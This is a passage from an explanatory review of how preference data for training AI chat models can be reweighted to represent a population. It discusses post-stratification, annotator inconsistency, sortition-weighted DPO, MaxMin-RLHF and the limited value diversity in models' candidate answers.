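where P is a group's share of the population and S its share of the pool. Here that is (0.5 − 0.2) × 12 points, or 3.6 points. How much people disagree within each age group doesn't appear in the formula. That disagreement adds noise to each group's average, but the noise shrinks as the group grows, while the gap between the averages remains.

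A small gap is worth correcting only in a large enough sample, though. With 1,000 annotators answering this question, weighting cuts the typical error from 3.9 points to 2.0, but with fewer than about 110 it increases it, because weighting adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Many preference datasets have far fewer than 110 judgments per prompt. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so a prompt usually has a single judge. A reward model combines evidence from similar prompts, so the relevant sample size is somewhere between one judgment and the whole dataset, but the exact number is unknown.

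Reweighting can also make little difference when the group difference is real. In POPQUORN, Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points more offensive on a five-point scale than White annotators did. If a pool were 5% Black instead of 13%, with White annotators making up the difference, correcting the shares would raise the average rating by 0.02 points. This would change very few decisions, mainly those on comments already close to a cut-off.

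The low percentages are a bigger problem for ignorability. If demographics explain a few per cent of the disagreement between annotators, other characteristics or chance must explain the rest. Some of those characteristics, such as patience or enthusiasm for technology, probably also affect who signs up to judge AI answers. Demographic weights correct for them only to the extent that they correlate with age, race and other demographic traits. A small correction therefore doesn't show that the pool was nearly representative before weighting.

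### Whether people reward what they say they want

One alternative is to ask people what they want from a model and weight the data on those stated priorities. PRISM allows a test of this because, before judging any answers, its participants rated how important seven qualities of an AI answer were to them, such as factuality, safety and creativity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 of the participants.

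They measured each quality with a proxy in the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety and the number of phrases introducing another view for diversity of viewpoints. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on its proxy. The average effect was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Length, which the survey never asked about, had a much larger effect. Answers one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher.

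People's stated priorities may still be meaningful, since most of the stand-ins were poor. For example, people didn't find answers with more cautionary phrases any safer. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who prioritised a quality rated models with a reputation for it about 0.9 points higher. Specific requests were also informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less credit for length.

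Personal information did little to help predict people's choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, put 65.8% of unseen pairs of answers in the right order. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding demographics and experience with AI reduced it by 0.55 percentage points, presumably because the model learned patterns from its training participants that didn't hold for others. The largest gain from any kind of personal information was 0.13 points, while a better model without personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

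People in PRISM seem to differ in stable ways, especially in how much they like long answers. But Chen and colleagues had only about six conversations per person, too few to estimate these differences for individuals. Estimates from two random halves of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated. Like the toxicity studies, this tested predictions about individuals. It leaves open whether a group with different priorities would have a different average preference, which is what matters for weighting.

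### Other traits to weight on

To be useful for weighting, a trait must also have a known population share. Pollsters weight on age, sex, race and education largely because census agencies count them. Petrova and colleagues limited their study to two countries partly because they needed census data for post-stratification.

Politics is the most practical trait to add to the weighting, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center found that demographic weighting hardly changed the excess of Democrats in the opt-in polls that Mercer and colleagues studied, so a pool that looks right demographically can still be politically lopsided. No census measures party support, but Pew runs a survey partly to fill this gap. According to Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026), Pew invited people at a sample of postal addresses, and 5,511 answered online,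 on paper or by phone. Pew estimates from their answers that 43% of US adults are Republicans or lean Republican, and 47% are Democrats or lean Democratic. The survey also measures religion and frequency of internet use. Pew Research Center (2026) weights its own panel on all three traits, and on volunteering, which the Census Bureau measures.

Party affiliation is likely to help most in predicting preferences on political prompts. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of describing a person to a model that predicts their ratings. Demographics, including party, improved predictions a lot for questions from a political opinion survey but little for judgments of hate speech or toxicity.

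A description of a person's values usually predicted their ratings better than demographics did. One language model wrote the description from a sample of the person's ratings, and a second used it to predict the rest. Sorting people into eight types of values kept most of the useful information in two of the four large datasets. PRISM was the only one of the six datasets to cover chat preferences, and its results were too noisy to show whether this extends to AI answers.

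Even if it does, values would be hard to use as weights, because nobody knows what share of the population belongs to each type. The types come from ratings, and the people missing from the pool haven't rated anything. A developer could instead write a short values questionnaire and give it to both the annotators and a random sample of the public. That would be expensive, and the PRISM results suggest the questionnaire might not capture what drives people's choices.

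Familiarity with AI is a plausible trait to weight on because it probably affects who joins a preference study. Only 10% of the PRISM participants in the analysis by Chen and colleagues said they were not familiar with language models, even though the data date from late 2023. It is less clear whether people who rarely use AI want different answers. The analysis found no sign that familiarity was related to how well participants' ratings matched their stated priorities, but this doesn't show whether familiar and unfamiliar users have the same preferences on average. A random-sample survey could provide population figures by asking about AI use, but these would need frequent updates because AI use changes much faster than age or education.

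### Answers that are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many judgments don't record something the annotator wants, contrary to the assumption made so far. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One PRISM participant rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

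Their most widely quotable result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. To get it, they had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of the person's ratings

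A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median, so "filtering" means dropping half of them. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They did this with all annotators, with the more consistent half and with the less consistent half.

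The 18.6% is probably too high for the effect of filtering alone. The paper's appendix reports that 17 labels changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts, but 17 changes across 150 prompts is about 11%.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give very different ratings to prompts on the same theme, which the formula would count as inconsistency. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the other half may therefore remove people who are more lenient, or who distinguish more sharply between mild and severe requests, along with careless annotators.

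The evidence from near-identical prompts is more convincing. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" had an average harm rating of 80, compared with 65 for the other.

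Weights can't fix this, because they change how much a judgment counts relative to other people's without changing the judgment itself. Even with a perfectly representative sample for the reactor prompts, the average would still depend on which wording the developer used, and no set of population shares could determine which of the two figures was people's real view.

A developer also can't avoid the problem by giving less weight to groups that answer erratically. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their inconsistency measure. Finding unreliable judgments requires asking the same person the same thing again. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. Repeating 5% adds about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting based on these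 checks would produce a better reward model.

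## What happened when preference data were reweighted before training?

Developers reweight preference data by applying weights to the training loss, whereas pollsters apply them to an average. If an annotator has a weight of 2, the loss on that person's judgments counts double. It is harder to tell whether this helped than it is with a poll, because a trained model's behaviour depends on much more than the weights. Only a handful of experiments have tried it. In a simulation that met the main assumptions of survey weighting, reweighting largely corrected a model's average predictions, at least for a common label. With real preference data, it produced a small improvement. A rival method that discarded 90% of the data did better, for reasons that remain unclear.

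### Copying the labels of under-represented annotators

The simplest way to give an annotator's judgment more weight is to repeat it in the training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights and then copies the labels of under-represented annotators until each group has its population share. They tested it on models that detect offensive language and hate speech in tweets. Detecting these is easier than choosing between two chat answers, but a skewed annotator pool causes the same kind of problem in both tasks.

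In their example, the population is half type A and half type B, but each tweet has six labels from type A and only three from type B. Dividing population shares by sample shares gives

w_A = 0.5 / (6/9) = 0.75

w_B = 0.5 / (3/9) = 1.5

A dataset can't contain three quarters of a label, so PAIR multiplies both weights by 4/3, which makes them 1 and 2. Each B label then appears twice, and the tweet has 12 labels, half from each type. When scaling doesn't produce whole numbers, the weights need rounding, which leaves some imbalance. The copies add no new information. Kish's formula gives the 12 labels an effective sample size of 8, slightly less than the nine labels that people supplied.

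To test PAIR, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets labelled by real annotators and calculated p, the share who found each tweet offensive. They then simulated the two types of annotator. Type A calls a tweet offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, cut off at 0 and 1. With β at 0.2, a tweet that offended half of the real annotators would offend 30% of type A and 70% of type B. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.3 and drew simulated labels for four datasets: one with equal numbers of each type, two with too many type-A annotators, and one corrected with PAIR. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, five times on each dataset.

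For offensive language, models trained on the skewed datasets predicted too little offence on average, and the error grew with β. This is to be expected, since a pool that is two-thirds type A lowers the average by up to β/3, or 10 percentage points at the largest β. PAIR brought the error close to that of models trained on the representative dataset at every β.

The F1 score, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no decisions match the labels, hardly differed between the four datasets. A shift of a few points in the predicted probability changes the decision only for tweets near the cut-off. A developer who looked only at F1 would therefore have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

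The calibration result is weaker than it may sound because it concerns the average over all tweets, where errors in opposite directions cancel. An earlier version of the paper described a stricter measure, the average error on individual tweets, but the team had not calculated it. When they did, it got worse as β grew, as did the F1 scores. PAIR restored the overall rate of offensive labels, but there is little evidence that it made predictions for individual tweets more accurate.

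For hate speech, PAIR did not improve calibration or F1. For β between 0.10 and 0.20, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration of the four models. Eckman and colleagues attribute these results to the rarity of hate speech, which made up about 17% of the labels, combined with the design of the simulation.

The cut-off at zero probably explains much of this. If none of the real annotators called a tweet hateful and β is 0.2, type A stays at 0% and type B rises to 20%, so the simulated population is at 10%. But the paper's formula compares the model's predictions with the original share, which is 0%. The skewed pool, at 6.7%, is closer to 0% than the representative pool is. Among tweets that divided the real annotators roughly evenly, where the cut-off has no effect, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

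Ignorability held by design in all of these tests. Type-B annotators differed from each other only by chance, so the three in the dataset were a fair sample of type B, and the dataset's only fault was that it had too few of them. The experiment shows that a correction can carry through training to a model's average predictions when the correction's assumptions hold, but it can't show how often those assumptions hold for real annotators.

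An experiment with health data suggests that the makeup of the test set also matters. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) trained a prediction model with and without survey weights in its loss. The two versions performed almost identically on an unweighted test set. When the test set was weighted too, the model trained with weights scored slightly higher, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The paper recommends that a team able to make only one change weight the evaluation rather than the training. Similarly, if a developer corrects preference data for training but tests the model on judgments from the original skewed pool, the correction can look useless or even harmful.

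### Weighting by lottery

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reweighted real preference data from PRISM and trained chat models on the result. The method, first called DemPO (democratic preference optimization), borrows from sortition, the lottery that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members from a pool of volunteers. The lottery has quotas so that the panel resembles the population even if the volunteers don't.

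Many different panels would usually satisfy the quotas, so the organisers must decide how likely each one should be. Sana and colleagues used a rule called leximin, which makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

Suppose there are 10 volunteers, of whom eight are under 45, and a panel of four must be half younger and half older. Both older volunteers will always be on the panel, so their chance of selection is 1. Each younger volunteer's chance is 2/8, or 0.25. The 4-to-1 ratio is the same one that post-stratification gave in the medical example. With one quota, the lottery is just another way to calculate familiar weights. It becomes more useful with several overlapping quotas. (Here, unlike in inverse-probability weighting, a high chance of selection means a large weight, because the lottery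 most often picks people whose group is scarce in the pool.)

The researchers tried two ways of using the lottery. For the Hard Panel, they drew a single panel of 145 people whose demographics roughly matched US adults on seven traits, and trained only on those people's 5,737 preference pairs. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 PRISM participants with usable data, and weighted each person by their chance of being on a panel. The loss is

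L_soft = Σ q_i L_i / Σ q_i

where q_i is person i's chance of selection and L_i is the average DPO loss on that person's pairs. For one pair, the loss is

−log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the chat model's log-ratios as scores. Because L_i is an average, somebody who judged many answers has no more influence than somebody equally likely to be chosen who judged few.

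The two schemes are closely related. The Hard Panel's loss is the average of L_i over the 145 members. If the researchers drew panels over and over, person i would be in a fraction q_i of them, so the average of the Hard Panel losses would be

(1/145) × Σ q_i L_i

The chances add up to 145, the number of seats, so this is exactly the Soft Panel loss. For any given model, the Soft Panel loss therefore equals the average Hard Panel loss over all possible panels.

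A single panel estimates the same thing as the Soft Panel, but with more noise. Kish's effective sample size for the Soft Panel is (Σ q_i)² / Σ q_i², where q_i is person i's chance of selection. Because no chance can exceed 1, the effective size is at least 145, and it equals 145 only if the lottery always picks the same people. From a survey researcher's point of view, the Soft Panel is better because it is at least as precise and keeps everyone who had a chance of selection.

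### The small panel won

The researchers used DPO to train four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that had no chat training. Two were the Hard and Soft Panels, a third used all the PRISM data without weights, and a fourth used only data from participants in PRISM's census-matched US sample.

The standard for what Americans want was a set of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the answers from the four trained models and the original model five times per question, with the answers presented in random order.

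The score in the table is the average number of rival answers, out of four, that a model's answer beat. All four versions trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data trained on each pair more often.

| Training data | People | Pairs | Times the model saw each pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
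| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Soft Panel model beat the unweighted model 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the model trained on the US subset 57.6% of the time. The ranking was the same for smaller Llama models (one and three billion parameters), but the gap between the Soft Panel and unweighted models was smaller.

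Comparing the Soft Panel with the unweighted data is the closest thing to a direct test of reweighting, since both used the same people and answers. Training on unweighted preferences raised the model's score by 0.44, and adding the weights raised it by only another 0.08.

Even this small gain may not come entirely from better representation. The unweighted model was trained on all pairs equally, so people who had judged more answers counted for more. The Soft Panel both removed that advantage and corrected the demographics, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The judge's bias toward longer answers is a less likely explanation. Longer answers won 53.7% of all comparisons, so the Soft Panel's answers would have to be longer in about three quarters of comparisons for length alone to produce a 52% win rate.

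### Why would a tenth of the data do better?

It is less clear why the Hard Panel did so much better than the Soft Panel. The two have the same objective on average over possible panels, so the Hard Panel's demographic targets can't explain the difference.

Sana and colleagues suggested that the leximin lottery might explain why the panel it selected outperformed the US subset. The lottery keeps people with rare combinations of traits from having almost no chance of selection, and gives people with identical traits the same chance. But these properties describe the odds before the draw and make no difference to a particular panel once it has been drawn. The Soft Panel used the same odds with far more people, so it should have benefited too if leximin were responsible.

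Chance is one possible explanation. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel, and another 145 people might have produced a better or worse model. The confidence intervals don't account for this, because they come from resampling the questions and rankings. They measure how reliably this Hard Panel model beat the others, not how Hard Panels perform in general.

Repetition may also explain the models' scores, which rise with the number of times each model was trained on its pairs, from two to 20. Training on a pair more often lets a model fit it more closely. Because Llama-3.1-8B had no earlier chat training, fitting any reasonable set of preferences more closely might make it a better assistant overall. GPT-5.2 could then have ranked its answers higher for being clearer or more helpful, regardless of who supplied the preferences.

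The researchers did check a related explanation, that the models with less data had changed more during training. The Hard Panel model's parameters had moved about 17% further from their starting point than the Soft Panel model's, so the researchers retrained the Hard Panel and US-subset models for fewer steps, until all the models had moved about the same distance. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US subset fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. The US-subset model had also moved furthest in the original runs without ranking first, so the size of the update doesn't seem to explain the ranking.

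But this check only partly addresses repetition. Even in the shorter run, the Hard Panel model was trained on each pair about 12 times, compared with two for the Soft Panel. A better control, which none of the five models provides, would be to train for the same number of steps on 145 people drawn at random from PRISM with no quotas. If that model did equally well, the quotas would have contributed nothing. Training on several such panels and several Hard Panels would also show how much the results depend on which people happened to be drawn.

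The panel's make-up is another reason for doubt. The quotas described US adults, but the researchers filled them from PRISM's worldwide pool because there were too few Americans to meet every target. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A British retiree could fill a place meant for an American retiree. This substitution assumes that people with the same demographics want the same things from a chat model in both countries.

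A panel that was only 39% American beat a PRISM subset recruited to represent the United States. This might mean that nationality matters less than the traits the panel matched, including religion and others that the US sample had no quotas for. It might equally mean that the evaluation measured something other than closeness to American preferences.

Americans wrote the principles, but GPT-5.2 turned them into questions and decided which of the models' answers followed the principles best. No American judged any of the answers. GPT-5.2's five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, which shows that it was consistent but not whether Americans would agree with it. In a more convincing test, a new random sample of US adults would compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

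In the version of the study for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the researchers are more cautious about the Hard Panel. They add tests of other panel sizes and weighting functions, along with a second preference dataset, and conclude that the correction is useful but "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel gave the best result on PRISM, while the Soft Panel was more competitive when choosing a panel meant discarding much better data. This makes sense, since demographic quotas don't account for how carefully someone judged the answers.

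Both schemes drew on people who had already joined PRISM, so neither could recover the views of people who would never have signed up. The Hard Panel's success is therefore not evidence for recruiting a representative panel in the first place.

### How much is there for weights to change?

These results can also be judged by how different a model would be if it learned from one group alone. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of data from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants.

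Training on different groups' ratings produced consistent but small differences. On average across seven kinds of model, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training.

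These figures suggest a rough limit on how much reweighting could change the model's behaviour here. Suppose weighting reduces men's share of a pool from 80% to 50%. If behaviour changes in proportion to that share, the model's toxicity score would change by 0.3 × 0.035, or about 0.01. The real relationship may not be proportional, and other groups or subjects could differ more. Still, gains as small as the Soft Panel's would not be surprising, even if the weights are right.

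Some routine design choices mattered more than whether the model learned from women or men. Training on a five-point toxicity scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when Ali and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories. When several people had rated the same answer, replacing their ratings with the majority rating cut the improvement to 0.158. Both changes discarded ratings, so some of the loss may be due to having less data. Even so, a developer could easily lose more by combining annotators' ratings badly than they would gain by weighting them.

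A model, GPT-4o-mini, scored toxicity and emotional awareness in this study too. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time, but a low toxicity score doesn't mean the women in the study would have preferred the model trained on their ratings.

### Weights that serve other purposes

Other ways of weighting annotators can also work against population weights. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. This is reasonable if disagreement comes from carelessness, but it gives less weight to contested comparisons, where the balance between groups is most likely to decide the result. In the medical example, the corrected vote was 55% to 45%, so a method that favors agreement would give this comparison almost no weight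 in training, whichever answer came out ahead.

Other methods try to remove each annotator's personal biases. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), preference data can reveal how annotators' biases differ, but not a bias that the whole pool shares. The data might show, for example, that one annotator favours long answers more than another does, but not whether the whole pool favours them too much. The developer has to decide in advance which features count as bias and which as quality, a choice the researchers consider normative. Meng's data defect correlation poses a similar problem, because nobody can calculate it from the sample alone.

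*Graph-Preference Learning* (2026) is closer in purpose to the Soft Panel. When annotators are connected to each other, for instance through a shared platform or institution, the best-connected groups can be over-represented. The method uses these connections to reweight each person's feedback to represent a chosen target population. In experiments with simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard methods did. However, it needs information about how annotators are connected, which typical preference datasets lack.

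### Representative judgments can leave a group worse off

Even an accurate correction may not help every under-represented group. Chen and Lee (2026) studied this in *Whose Judgments Count?*, using judgments from 16,221 Americans about whether they would remove comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They simulated moderation rather than training a model. They drew teams of 20 people with a chosen demographic mix, and let one randomly chosen team member who had rated a comment decide whether to remove it. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed.

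The reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12% as the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%. A pool that matched the US population removed 17.5% of the toxicity that women perceived, while one that matched Reddit's mostly male moderators removed 12.1%. For Hispanic users, the reduction was 26.6% with the representative pool and about 15% with pools that matched either people who had worked as moderators or Reddit's published figures.

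These effects are much larger than those in the experiments with trained models. Removing a comment is a yes-or-no decision by one person, so changing who decides directly affects the result. Some of the effect may also be an artefact. If few members of a group rated a comment, the person who removes it could also be the one whose rating represents the group's view, unless the scoring excludes that person.

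But the representative pool did not protect everyone equally. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in every pool, between 10.6% and 13.5%, even though some pools contained a larger share of Black people than the population does. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were also less protected than others in every pool. They reached equal protection only when lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up more than about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five people made each decision. Post-stratification weights groups to match their share of the population, so it would never give them that much influence.

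## Why can correctly weighted data still leave a group's preferences out of the model?

Even when every group is weighted by its share of the population and its annotators are typical of it, the trained model can fail to reflect what a group wants. A single reward model averages the group's preferences with everyone else's. Annotators may never have seen an answer the group would have liked. A large network trained for long enough can also end up much the same with or without weights.

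### One score for everyone

Some people who tell a chat model that they are struggling with a loss would want it to appeal to their faith, and others would want secular comfort. This example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset. Suppose that 90% of a population prefers the secular answer, A, 70% of the time, and the other 10% prefers the religious answer, B, 90% of the time.

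If the annotator pool contains nobody from the smaller group, A wins 70% of the comparisons, and a reward model will score it 0.85 above B. With correct weights, A's share becomes

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%

and the gap falls to 0.58. The weights have done their job, but A still wins. B would draw level only if the smaller group had a third of the total weight, more than three times its share of the population.

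Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. In the formula behind DPO, the best possible chat model multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. The trained model would write B 0.02% of the time if the data left out the smaller group. With correct weights, it would still write B only 0.3% of the time, even though more than a third of the weighted judgments favour B.

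This outcome can be fair if everyone has to get the same answer, since most people prefer A and the smaller group has had its proportionate say. The case for calling it fair is weaker if the same people lose on every prompt about religion, because the model then treats them much as it would if nobody had consulted them. It is weakest when the model doesn't need to give everyone the same answer and could ask whether faith matters to the person, or take into account that they mentioned praying.

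Weights correct the sample, but a developer also has to choose a rule for combining people's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

### Votes and strength of preference

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for a varied population should maximise the average of people's scores, which can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group that prefers A 57% of the time, and the other 10% belong to a group that prefers B 98% of the time. A wins with 51.5% of the weighted votes. But in the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is 0.28 higher than B's for the larger group, while B's is 3.89 higher for the smaller one, so B's average score is higher by 0.14. Averaging these scores treats consistent choices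 as a sign of strong preferences, which is debatable, but it allows a strong minority preference to outweigh a mild majority one.

Anonymous preference data can't reveal this average. A 51.5% vote for A could come from these two groups, whose average score favours B, or from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent and the average score favours A.

A developer who can weight annotators by group already knows which group each annotator belongs to, but direct methods such as DPO make poor use of that information. Shirali and colleagues considered an ideal dataset in which one person from each of several equal-sized groups judges every pair of responses. They found a loss that leads to the model with the best average score, but it uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree.

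To see why this works, suppose two groups of equal size prefer A 70% and 10% of the time. Both will choose A in 7% of cases and B in 27%. The logarithm of 7/27 is −1.35, exactly the sum of the groups' score gaps (0.85 and −2.20), and half of that is the average gap. The remaining 66% of cases, in which the groups disagree, go unused.

They then proved that when there are more than three groups, no better loss of this kind exists. Any loss that is sure to find the right model given enough data must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the loss, like DPO's, depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the chat model and the starting model. Unanimous pairs are rare when there are many groups, and the discarded pairs are those where representation matters most.

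A developer can get around this result by training a separate reward model for each group, averaging their scores, and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This method uses all the judgments, but it only works if each group supplied enough judgments to train its own reward model.

Standard training methods can also serve people badly on average, not just minorities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average satisfaction any model could achieve with what each method achieves in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, the shortfall can be unbounded, depending on which pairs of answers annotators compare. Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a model whose answers no rival can beat more than half the time, has the best worst-case guarantee. We can infer little about typical performance from these worst-case results.

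### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a more radical rule. It trains a reward model for each group, then looks for the chat model that maximises

the smallest, across groups, of (the group's average score − the penalty)

This objective doesn't depend on group size, so a group that makes up 10% of the population counts as much as the other 90%. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea to DPO by adjusting each group's weight during training to even out performance across groups.

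Preference data don't set a common zero for the groups' scores, so it is hard to say which group is worst off. In the first version of the example, the larger group scores A 0.85 above B and the smaller group scores B 2.20 above A. Suppose we ignore the penalty. If the developer shifts each group's two scores so that they average zero, the worst-off group does best when the model writes each answer half of the time. If the developer instead gives each group's less preferred answer a score of zero, which fits the data equally well, the worst-off group does best when the model writes A 72% of the time.

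Shirali and colleagues proved that only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this ambiguity, which excludes the MaxMin rule. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) gets around it by assuming that scores depend linearly on known features of the text, which makes the scores comparable across groups.

One concern about MaxMin-RLHF is that it needs a good reward model for the worst-off group, which may also be the group with the least data. In a repeat of one of the original experiments, on writing film reviews, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the method served it nearly as well as the majority.

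Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, trains one layer on everyone's judgments to detect features that people care about, such as brevity. Each group then gets its own mix of these features. The larger group's data help the layer learn the features, so a small group's data only have to determine its mix. The table shows how well each method served simulated minorities in two tasks. A method with perfect knowledge of the minority's preferences would have scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

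| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In maths, it became a slight disadvantage once the minority supplied 15% of the data, presumably because the group then had enough data of its own. The MaxMin scores in maths are erratic, with a better result at 1% than at 5%, so small differences may not mean much. The groups also overlapped by design. In the review task, the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted a mixture of concise and positive ones. A real group that differs from everyone else in a way the shared features don't capture would gain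 less from sharing.

### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single score with a small set of reward models. They train and weight the models so that, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the models preferring answer A is close to the share of people who prefer it. In the example, models with a combined weight of 64% would favour the secular answer and the rest would favour the religious one.

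The developer trains a separate chat model on each reward model. Users could then see several answers side by side, choose the chat model that suits them, or get an answer from a model drawn at random according to the shares. With the random draw, users would see the religious answer about 36% of the time instead of 0.3%.

The method needs several judgments of each pair but not the judges' identities. If the pool is skewed, the developer still has to weight the votes first. Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human votes. Two to four reward models were often enough to match the split between annotators better than any single reward model that always picks a winner.

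However, a set of reward models can match the splits without any of them representing a real group. Many different populations could produce the same splits, so the reward model that favours the religious answer here might favour the secular majority's answer on the next prompt. Halpern and colleagues also show that removing the reward models that disagree most with the population causes a limited loss in overall accuracy. This guards against extreme views, but it could also exclude a small group whose preferences are merely unusual. Halpern and colleagues think that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population.

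### Answers that nobody saw

All of these methods need comparisons that reveal what a group wants. For example, if the models that wrote the candidate answers never produced a religious answer, no annotator could choose one. Reweighting would not help, because it only changes how much existing judgments count, and none of them would favour a religious answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts about subjects such as travel or writing and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and the last was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. They focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular and rational values,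 and "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

People in every country differed widely on both contrasts. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, they all leaned almost exclusively towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered. That figure is fairly rough, because each person's score is based on a handful of choices, so some of the variation between people is noise.

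Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this, an average of only 15% of four-answer sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one, across the models. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help.

The team then checked whether training could overcome this lack of variety. For each PRISM prompt, they had GPT-4o choose the answer closer to a given value, such as traditional values. In effect, this gave all the weight to the group holding that value. Even so, when judged on that value, the fine-tuned models beat the original model only about as often as expected by chance.

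In negatively correlated sampling, one model writes all four answers together and is instructed to make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%. Fine-tuned models then beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time, although all the candidate answers came from a single model.

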